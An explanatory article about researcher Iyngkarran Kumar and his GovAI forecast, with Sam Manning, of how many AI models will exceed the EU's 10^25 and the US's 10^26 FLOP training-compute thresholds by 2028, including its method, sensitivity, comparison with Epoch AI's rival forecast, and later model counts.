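# Iyngkarran Kumar's forecast of how many AI models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds

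## Who Iyngkarran Kumar is and why regulators count training compute

Iyngkarran Kumar is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions can steer the development of AI. He is known for forecasting how many AI models will exceed the amounts of training compute that some regulations use to decide which models to cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 24 April 2025) estimates that by the end of 2028 developers will have released about 165 models trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations, and about 81 trained with more than 10^26.

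A floating point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on a computer. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a US export rule from the last days of the Biden administration set one at 10^26. Few or no models exceeded each threshold when officials drafted it. Kumar and Manning warn that if a government misjudges how fast the number of models above a threshold will rise, it may build too small an office to enforce its own rules, or may burden far more companies than it meant to.

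### Career and publications

Kumar took an undergraduate degree in natural sciences at Durham University, specialising in physics and computer science. According to ERA, a fellowship programme for junior researchers interested in existential risk, he spent much of his second and third years reading about the dangers of advanced AI and wrote his dissertation on neural network interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In 2023 he joined ERA's eight-week summer programme in Cambridge as an AI governance fellow. There he estimated how much human labour large cyberattacks take, to help judge when AI systems might be able to carry them out. ERA says he then became a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute, where he worked on forecasting the effects of advanced AI and on "takeoff speeds", meaning how quickly AI capabilities might rise once they start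 to accelerate.

The forecast lists Kumar's affiliation as the University of Edinburgh, and the journal version specifies its Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation. He did the work as a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project, and GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes them as a mix of early-career people and established professionals new to the field. The paper's date suggests he was in the cohort that started in January 2025. Sam Manning, the second author, is a GovAI researcher who otherwise writes mostly about the economics of AI.

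Kumar's current position is unclear. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists him under GovAI, but the list is partly out of date. It also places another former fellow, Claire Dennis, at GovAI, although she works at Microsoft according to the text above the list. The forecast is the only paper under Kumar's name in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and any work he has published since is hard to trace.

Kumar and Manning posted *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* on the preprint server arXiv in April 2025, and GovAI put it on its website. That summer it was a poster at the Workshop on Technical AI Governance, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and a journal version followed. The preprint's abstract describes the growth as superlinear, which means that each year adds more models than the year before. The workshop abstract gives the same headline numbers but adds that the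 growth is subexponential, so the total does not keep multiplying by the same factor every year.

Kumar has also posted informal comments, which he did not develop into papers, on the EA Forum. This is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize risks from AI. In one comment, written before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he suggested that "scaffolding" could greatly improve the reasoning of language models. Scaffolding is software that breaks a hard problem into easier ones, has a model solve them, and combines the answers. He wrote that GPT-5 or GPT-6 with scaffolding could perhaps reach a level of general reasoning that larger models alone would not. This bears on his later work on compute thresholds, because scaffolding can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. In another comment,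 from 2023 or later, he complained that effective altruists were letting hostile and poorly argued criticism go unanswered. He argued that careful, heavily qualified analysis does not spread on Twitter, and he wanted more op-eds and threads that replied bluntly.

### What training compute measures

During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the data well. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. It is easily confused with a speed because "FLOPS", with a capital S, often stands for operations per second.

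An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. At that speed, one chip would take more than 300 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips would take just under twelve days, or about a month at 40% of peak speed, which is more typical of a large training run. A training run above the threshold is therefore an industrial-scale project, and few organisations could have attempted one when the EU was drafting its law.

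For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training text)

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, roughly two when the model makes its prediction and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. When a company does not publish these counts, outsiders can sometimes estimate the total, less precisely, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

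Because the amounts vary so widely, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much compute as training one with 10^25, so a developer using the same type of chip would need ten times as many chips or ten times as long. Kumar and Manning give 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in their data. A model trained with one order of magnitude less compute, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

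### Why regulators use it as a first filter

Regulators worry about what a model can do and whether someone could use it to do serious harm, not about compute itself. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for using compute anyway in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that it is currently the best single measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a closer look.

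The argument for counting training compute starts from its link to capability. Other things being equal, models trained with more compute tend to predict text better and perform better across a wide range of tasks. The link is statistical, but it is strong enough that the models with the largest training runs have usually been among the most capable of their time, and new and poorly understood abilities are most likely to appear in them first.

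An equally important reason to count training compute is that a developer knows the approximate total before training begins, because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data in advance and has to reserve the chips. A regulator can ask for notice at that point. Tests of dangerous capabilities require a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release, so a threshold based on either would apply later, possibly after the harm has occurred.

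Compute can also be measured, and outsiders can check it to some degree because data centres and cloud providers keep records of what their customers use. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts university laboratories and small start-ups without the law having to define either.

Heim and Koessler are just as clear that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A specialised model, in biology for instance, might be dangerous at a fraction of the size of a chatbot. Scaffolding, and letting a model reason for longer before it answers, add ability that training compute doesn't measure. They conclude that a threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should decide which safeguards a model needs. That seems right, and it means that a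 count of models above a threshold measures how much work regulators will have, but not how many of those models are dangerous.

### The European line at 10^25

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. All providers of these models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

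Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this second group once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can place models below the threshold in the group on other grounds.

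Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Kumar and Manning date the Act to December 2023, when negotiators reached political agreement; it entered into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a little over three months after the forecast appeared, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, although the paper raises the possibility that those models would be exempt. The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so its count should include these older models. The Commission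 can raise or lower the compute threshold as the technology changes.

### The American line at 10^26

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export control meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. It restricted where companies could send advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful models. (Weights are the learned parameters; anyone who has a copy can run the model.) The Framework called models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "controlled models", except those whose weights were already public.

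Companies never had to comply with most of the rule, which was one of the two laws that motivated the forecast. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement came nineteen days after the date on Kumar and Manning's paper.

The earlier rule is no longer in force, but California's SB 53, a transparency law for large AI developers enacted in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model". GovAI now says that legal requirements in California and New York, as well as the EU, will shape its research on how companies manage risk. An estimate of how many models will exceed 10^26 operations is therefore still useful, though for different laws from the one Kumar and Manning had in mind.

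### From models above a line to models under a rule

Kumar and Manning list reasons why the number of models above a threshold could be higher or lower than the number regulated. Neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model that a Chinese company trains and offers only in China. It was uncertain whether image and video generators count as general-purpose AI under the European law. Companies might also withhold models from a jurisdiction, or keep training compute just below the threshold, to avoid regulatory duties. These factors would all make the forecast overestimate how many models a regulator must oversee.

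On the other hand, the rules may reach companies that modify someone else's model, and one original model can have many modified versions. The forecast leaves these out. Kumar and Manning do not try to estimate the size of either effect, and they probably could not have done so in early 2025, before any regulator had applied the rules to a real case.

Few models exceeded the regulatory thresholds when Kumar and Manning made their forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and only two were above the American threshold of 10^26. But over the previous decade, the compute used to train a typical notable model had grown by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, training runs become ten times larger every 17 to 20 months. A run that only the richest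 companies can afford today becomes routine for them in two or three years, and many others can afford it too, while the thresholds stay fixed. Kumar and Manning set out to estimate how many models would exceed fixed thresholds if this growth continued.

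## How the forecast works, step by step

For each year from 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning estimate how much compute all AI work will use and what share of it will go to training. They then set the size of the largest training run, divide the year's training compute among models of different sizes, and count the models above each threshold, without predicting which companies will release them. They take the historical growth rate and the division between large and small models from past data. They use judgement, some of it borrowed from another forecast, to set the weight given to that growth rate, the future training share and the range for the largest run.

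### The historical data

The data come from Epoch AI's Notable Models dataset, a public list of models that are highly cited, costly, widely used, state of the art or historically significant. Kumar and Manning used 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. At the time, a model could qualify with 1,000 citations or a training cost of $1 million. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a guide to the dataset, now lists those thresholds as more than 5,000 citations, or a cost above both $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, so anyone repeating the forecast today would start with a somewhat different set of models. The list also favours prominent models, which affects how the forecast compares with later counts.

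The estimate of how developers divide compute among models leaves out 2024 because the record for that year was still incomplete. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add others. In early 2025, the entries for 2024 would therefore have included most of the very large models and too few of the smaller ones, which would have distorted the estimate.

Many of the dataset's compute figures are estimates. When a developer has published too little to calculate a model's total compute, Epoch AI can estimate it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 90% intervals for three grades of confidence: a "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31. The figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading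 model of 2023, is speculative. A few very large training runs make up most of each year's total compute, so errors in their figures affect the total much more than errors in the figures for small models.

Kumar and Manning did not use the simpler method of fitting a standard statistical distribution to the model sizes, such as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and moving it upwards each year. The thresholds lie among the largest models, and each year has only a few of those, so the many smaller models would largely determine the shape of the curve. The curve could fit most of the data well and still be badly wrong at the upper end, which is the only part that matters for counting models above a threshold.

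### Growth in AI computing

The historical data give growth of 6.3 times a year. For the future, Kumar and Manning also use a figure of 3.4 times a year from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean wrote it as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one:

0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1

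They then add random noise, so that growth differs from one simulated run to the next.

The choice of weights is a judgement, and it has a large effect because growth compounds. Over three years, computing would increase about 250-fold at the historical rate, 70-fold at the weighted rate and 40-fold at Dean's. Leaning towards Dean's rate seems sensible because Dean based it on limits on chip supply, in particular the capacity to package chips and to make the fast memory they need, whereas the historical rate would require growth from a small base to continue at the same pace on a much larger one.

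However, Kumar and Manning apply the 3.4 to all AI computing, while Dean's figure describes only the leading AI company. Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, as chips become 1.35 times as efficient and production grows by a factor of 1.65. Dean also expects the leading company's share of that stock to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, and multiplying 2.25 by 1.5 gives 3.4. Companies cannot all increase their shares at once. If Kumar and Manning had used 2.25, the weighted rate would have been about 3.3, and the total after four years would have been about two and a half times smaller.

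Later measurements suggest that a growth rate of 4.1 is too high for the world's AI computing power but about right for a leading developer's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because a handful of developers train most of the largest models, their growth rate may be more relevant to this forecast, so the mix-up probably distorts the forecast less than the arithmetic implies. The forecast's final year is less certain because Dean's projection of the chip stock ends in December 2027, and Dean expects growth in chip production to slow after that as factories run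 short of capacity to make the silicon itself.

### The share that goes into training

AI companies also use their chips to run models for customers, generate data and carry out experiments. Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI computing goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They multiply each year's total compute by this share to get that year's training compute.

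The percentages follow Dean, who estimated that OpenAI spent 40% of its compute on training runs in 2024. Dean projects that a leading company's share will stay at 40% through 2026, then fall from 30% to 20% during 2027 as the company moves chips to automated research. Dean calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast". Kumar and Manning extend it from one company to the whole industry, and their 30% for 2028 is higher than the final share in Dean's projection.

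Spending data now point to a much lower share. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing bill for 2024 included about $5 billion for research and development and about $2 billion for running its products, which would make the final runs only about 7% of the total.

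Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do and so get more FLOP per dollar, which means their share of spending somewhat understates their share of compute. But only a very large difference in efficiency could turn 7% into 40%. Dean counted all of a company's training runs, but Kumar and Manning need only the ones that end in a release. For a given amount of AI computing, a training share of 10% instead of 40% would make every model in the forecast a quarter as large. At growth of 4.1 times a year, that would delay the forecast by about a year.

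### The size of the largest run

The next quantity is the largest model share (LMS), the fraction of a year's training compute that goes to the largest training run. If developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in a year and the LMS is 0.2, the largest run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

In each simulated run, Kumar and Manning draw the LMS at random from a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), bounded between 0.05 and 0.50. The median is near 0.16, halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale.

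The LMS is a proxy for how much competition there is at the frontier. If the LMS is 0.05, a year's training compute is enough for twenty runs as large as the largest, so many companies could train models of nearly the same size. At 0.50 there is only enough for two such runs, and one company may be far ahead of the others.

Kumar and Manning can calculate the largest model share (LMS) for past years from the dataset, but the range for future years is a judgement about how the industry will develop. The past values are also uncertain, because any model missing from the dataset makes that year's total too small and the LMS too large, and an error in the estimate for the largest model also changes the LMS.

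### Dividing compute between large and small models

Kumar and Manning describe the division of a year's training compute with one formula:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute divided by that of the year's largest model, so a model trained with a tenth as much compute as the largest has m = 0.1. A(m) is the fraction of the year's training compute that goes into models of that size or smaller. The exponent k, called the allocation gradient, is the slope of the straight line the formula gives on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kumar and Manning base k on the historical data and draw it from the range 0.9 to 1.1.

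To find how much compute goes into a tenfold band of sizes, from m/10 up to m, subtract the value of A at the bottom of the band from its value at the top:

A(m) − A(m/10) = m^k − (m/10)^k = m^k × (1 − 10^−k)

For the next band down, m/10 replaces m, and the band's share of compute is smaller by a factor of 10^k. A higher k therefore concentrates compute in the largest models. With k = 1, each band receives ten times as much compute as the band below it. The top band gets 1 − 0.1 = 90%, the next gets 0.1 − 0.01 = 9%, and the one after that gets 0.9%.

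| Size relative to the largest run | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 to 1 | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| 1/100 to 1/10 | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The paper's main table of the division has misprinted percentages for the small bands. The FLOP amounts in the same table imply about 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

### Filling the bands and counting the models

For each band, the simulation picks model sizes at random within the band and subtracts each from the band's compute until none is left. It then counts the models above 10^25 FLOP, 10^26 FLOP and any other threshold of interest. Kumar and Manning repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times with new random draws. The median of the 1,000 counts is their central forecast, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

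That interval reflects the noise in growth and the ranges for the LMS and k. It doesn't include uncertainty about the training share or the weights in the growth rate, because those are the same in every run.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how much the LMS matters. Suppose developers use 10^30 FLOP for training in one year and k = 1. If the LMS is 0.05, the largest run uses 5 × 10^28 FLOP and the top band extends down to 5 × 10^27. This band receives 90% of the compute, or 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Kumar and Manning take the geometric mean of the band's two ends, about 1.6 × 10^28, as the typical model size. Dividing 9 × 10^29 by this gives about 56 models. The next band has a tenth of the compute, but its models are a tenth of the size, so it also holds about 56.

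If the LMS is 0.5, the largest run uses 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The typical model in the top band is then ten times larger than before, and the same 9 × 10^29 FLOP pays for only about 5 models. (The average sizes printed in the appendix are ten times too small for these bands, but the counts are right.)

Kumar and Manning do not state a general rule for the number of models in a band, but one follows from their assumptions. Call the year's training compute C, so that the largest run is LMS × C. If the simulation draws sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model in the top band is about 0.39 times as large as the largest. With k = 1, the number of models in the band is

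0.9 × C ÷ (0.39 × LMS × C) ≈ 2.3 ÷ LMS

Using the geometric mean, the typical model is 0.32 times the largest. The number of models is then 2.8 ÷ LMS, which reproduces the paper's figures of 56 and 5. The more exact version gives 46 and between 4 and 5. At the median LMS of 0.16, it gives between 14 and 15 models in every band.

C cancels out, so the number of models in a band does not depend on how much compute the industry has. This is why the forecast shows a steady count of models near the frontier. More compute raises the top of the range and leaves room for more bands, or parts of bands, above a fixed threshold. The number of models above the threshold is then roughly

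(2.3 ÷ LMS) × (orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run)

In a hypothetical year, all AI work uses 10^28 FLOP. With a training share of 40%, training uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and with an LMS of 0.16, the largest run uses 6.4 × 10^26. That is 0.81 orders of magnitude above the 10^26 threshold and 1.81 above the 10^25 threshold, so about 12 of the year's models exceed 10^26 and about 26 exceed 10^25. If total compute grows 4.1-fold by the next year and nothing else changes, the largest run grows by 0.61 orders of magnitude, and the counts rise to about 20 and 35.

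With the same growth each year, the yearly count rises by about nine models at a time. Because it rises by a steady number rather than a steady factor, Kumar and Manning can call the growth of the total both superlinear and subexponential.

The LMS affects the number of models above 10^25 FLOP much more than the number above 10^26. In the first invented year, lowering the LMS from 0.50 to 0.05 raises the number above 10^25 from about 11 to about 60, but the number above 10^26 only from about 6 to about 14. The second increase is smaller because a lower LMS produces more models in each band but also shrinks the largest run, in this case to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, only twice the higher threshold.

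## What the forecast predicts and how it has held up

Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will nearly quadruple between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, and that the number above 10^26 will rise more than elevenfold. The counts are cumulative, so a model released in 2023 still counts in 2028 even if nobody uses it any more.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP: median [90% interval] | Above 10^26 FLOP: median [90% interval] |
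|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 [32–64] | 7 [3–11] |
| 2026 | 77 [51–119] | 24 [12–38] |
| 2027 | 117 [76–201] | 47 [27–81] |
| 2028 | 165 [103–306] | 81 [45–148] |

The intervals extend further above the median than below it. For the 10^25 threshold in 2028, the upper end is 141 models above the median and the lower end is 62 below it. Under this model, a count far above the median is therefore more likely than one equally far below it.

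### How the yearly additions grow

The forecast's median estimates imply that developers will release 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total rises by 71% in 2026, 52% in 2027 and 41% in 2028, so growth slows in percentage terms even though more models are added each year.

The number of models added each year rises by 10, 8 and 8, close to the nine a year implied by about 14.5 models per order of magnitude and 4.1-fold growth in AI computing. For 2027 the same calculation gives a smaller rise, about 7, because the assumed share of computing used for training falls that year, which slows the growth of the largest training run. The match is about as good as one can expect, because the figures are medians and the difference between two medians is generally not the median difference. Since yearly releases rise by a roughly constant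 number, the total grows approximately with the square of time.

By the same rule, dividing the yearly additions by 14.5 gives the largest run the forecast implies for each year, which is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, 1.5 × 10^27 in 2026, 5 × 10^27 in 2027 and 2 × 10^28 in 2028. On these figures, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear in 2026 and the first above 10^28 in 2028.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

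Kumar and Manning reran the forecast, changing one input assumption at a time. The median number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 changes as follows.

| Change | Median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 165 |
| Largest model share (LMS) drawn from a uniform distribution | 137 |
| Other weights for the two growth rates | 150–195 |
| Training shares from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation | 221 |
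| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 |

A uniform distribution makes high values of the LMS more common, so the largest run takes more of each year's compute and fewer models fit into each band. The weights on the growth rates matter fairly little, though they look like the most arbitrary choice in the forecast, because even a sizeable error in growth moves the largest run by only a fraction of an order of magnitude each year, and each order of magnitude holds only 14 or 15 models.

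GATE's training shares raise the count, but data on spending for final training runs suggest a lower one. If those runs get 10% of AI compute, instead of 40% and later 30%, the 2028 total falls by about 30 models, based on the rule of 14.5 models per order of magnitude.

The choice of k matters most. At k = 0.6, a band gets about a quarter as much compute as the band above it, but its models are a tenth of the size, so it holds about two and a half times as many models. Models are then concentrated far below the frontier, where the 10^25 threshold lies by 2028. The resulting median of 359 is above 306, the top of the main forecast's 90% interval, so that interval leaves out a possibility that Kumar and Manning thought worth testing.

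Two of the sensitivity tables in the paper's appendix are identical, and one is probably a copying error. The error is more likely to be the later table, because its 2024 figure does not fit the tables around it. The preprint has no corrected version on arXiv, which lists only one submission, from April 2025.

### The test on past years

Kumar and Manning also ran their forecasting model on the years 2020 to 2023 and compared its output with the AI models in their dataset. Every observed count fell inside the forecast's 90% interval. In 2023, for example, the interval for AI models above 10^23 FLOP was 36 to 128, and the dataset had 54.

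This test is weak evidence that the forecast will be right. The ranges for the model's parameters came from the same years it was tested on, so the test mainly shows that the formula can reproduce the data behind it. The intervals are also wide, with the upper end for 2023 three and a half times the lower end. A harder test would set the parameters using data up to, say, 2020 and then predict the later years.

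The observed counts are incomplete. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, searched for models above 10^23 FLOP, whether or not they were notable, using leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. By the end of March 2024 they had found 81, plus 86 that might exceed the threshold but whose developers had published too little to confirm it. Models released in the first three months of 2024 are unlikely to explain the whole gap from 54. The 81 confirmed models would still fit inside the interval for 2023, but adding most of the 86 uncertain ones would push the total above it.

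### The missing smaller models

Kumar and Manning acknowledge this selection bias. The Notable Models dataset covers large models better than small ones, because a large model usually attracts attention at once, while a small one may need years to collect citations. If small models are missing, developers have been giving them more compute than the data show, so the true k is lower than 0.9 to 1.1 and the forecast is too low for thresholds far below the frontier.

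The bias can be large. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of these counted as notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a compute estimate.

In 2025 this undercount matters little for the European threshold, since 10^25 FLOP is less than two orders of magnitude below the largest runs. If the forecast is right, that gap will grow to 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2028, almost as large as the gap between 10^23 FLOP and the largest model of early 2025. A fourfold undercount at the European threshold in 2028 would put the true number of models well above 165.

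The bias would probably be smaller than fourfold because larger training runs cost much more. A training run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 2023 prices, which many companies and some universities can afford. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions in 2025, and will still cost millions in 2028 if computing gets about 1.3 times cheaper a year, as Epoch AI projects. Fewer organisations can afford that, and a model that expensive met the dataset's old $1 million criterion by its cost alone. Still, the bias is a reason to think that 165 is too low, and it makes the forecast run with a low k seem less implausible.

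### Epoch AI's rival forecast

Epoch AI published its own forecast on 30 May 2025, five weeks after Kumar and Manning's. Its researchers start with the largest training run rather than the computing power of the whole industry. They project the size of that run by multiplying the money invested in the hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and its hardware costs $200 billion by 2030.

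Epoch AI then projects how many notable models developers will release each year, assuming 18% annual growth, and draws the training compute of each one at random. The draws follow the historical distribution since 2010, measured relative to the largest training run and adjusted to produce a chosen number of models near the top. The forecast is the number of draws above a threshold. Epoch AI's method therefore takes the total number of models as an input, while Kumar and Manning's calculates it by dividing up the available compute.

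| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | about 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 | about 80 |

Epoch AI's figures are higher, even though its definition is narrower. It counts only notable models with a compute estimate, and it counts each original training run once, even if developers later build other models from it. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

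Faster growth of the largest run explains part of the gap, and the distribution of model sizes probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI expects about 11 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2030, and fewer before that, while Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 or 15. But most models in Epoch's historical data are much smaller than the largest run, so the count above 10^26 FLOP accelerates once the largest run is far enough past that threshold. In Epoch's median scenario, 10^26 FLOP is an average size for a notable model by 2030, and the total above the threshold reaches 235.

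Epoch AI also models a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off once the clusters now under construction are built, and an aggressive one, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. These scenarios result in about 10 and 80 models, respectively, at the start of 2027. Kumar and Manning's interval for the same date is much narrower, at 12 to 38. Epoch AI varies investment, the number of models and how closely they cluster near the largest in training compute all together, while Kumar and Manning hold some of their most uncertain inputs fixed. Epoch AI's wider range seems to better reflect what anyone could know in 2025.

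The Epoch AI researchers tested their method on years excluded from the data they used. Using data up to 2022, they predicted the number of new models in 2024 and were off by 5 on average across four thresholds; using data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. They extrapolated the growth of training compute directly, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of their investment projections, but it is still a better check than Kumar and Manning's.

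The two forecasts roughly agree until the end of 2026, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not independent. Both rely on Epoch AI's database, and Kumar and Manning took their growth rate from Romeo Dean, who commented on a draft of Epoch AI's forecast.

### Counts up to the middle of 2025

Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to the middle of 2025, is the best count to compare with the forecasts. It has 33 entries. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts rise from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which implies 34 by mid-2025.

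The pace of announcements fits too. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. Another six months at that rate would have brought the list to 45.

The data are too imprecise to confirm such close agreement. Only nine of the 33 entries have what Epoch AI calls a high-precision estimate, and eight have no figure. Epoch AI inferred from model quality and developer resources that those eight, which include OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, must have passed the threshold. It also lists 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be, and the count would be 55 if all of them were above it.

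Many of the other figures are estimates from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25.

The counting rule also adds some uncertainty. Epoch AI leaves out modified versions of a listed model, such as the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B, but it lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, although OpenAI may have built them on GPT-4o or a similar model. Under the stricter rule in Epoch AI's forecast, some of these entries might count as one model.

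### The higher threshold and the pause in pretraining

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for it starts at 5 × 10^25. The April 2025 count also had two models above 10^26, but Opus 4 came out in May, so Epoch AI must have revised at least one estimate downwards since then.

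Only scattered estimates are available for the rest of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is so close to the figure for Grok-3 that the two models may share an original training run, in which case Epoch AI's forecasting rule would count them once. A contributor to the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

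That makes three to five named models by the end of 2025, depending on how one counts Opus 4 and the two Groks. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 7, with an interval of 3 to 11, and Epoch AI's median was about 10. Both medians look somewhat high, but the count of named models is only a minimum, because companies may have trained others above 10^26 without disclosing it.

The largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the 3 × 10^26 that Kumar and Manning's forecast implies for 2025. The shortfall, if it is real, comes from how few other developers trained at nearly that scale.

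One reason is that companies found ways to improve their models with less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

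Developers instead put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the answers that succeed. The compute used for this counts towards a threshold because it is part of training, but it is harder for outsiders to measure. Epoch AI does not estimate the compute of reasoning models from their test scores, because these models also use extra compute when they answer, which does not count towards any training threshold.

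### What can be said about 2026

No comparable count seems to exist for the end of 2025 or for 2026. Epoch AI's list was still online in November 2026, but its newest models were from the middle of 2025. The European Commission could publish an official count, since *Article 52* requires providers to notify it when a model reaches the compute threshold, but it does not appear to have done so.

Information about the largest run is not much better. A page that Epoch AI had online in July 2026 still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at a third of the size that Kumar and Manning's forecast implies for 2026. But companies often keep the exact compute of their leading models secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes, so one of them may have passed 10^27 FLOP without announcing it.

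Money for larger training runs has been available. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates are close to Kumar and Manning's 4.1 after adjusting for falling chip prices. It is less certain how much of that compute goes into training released models.

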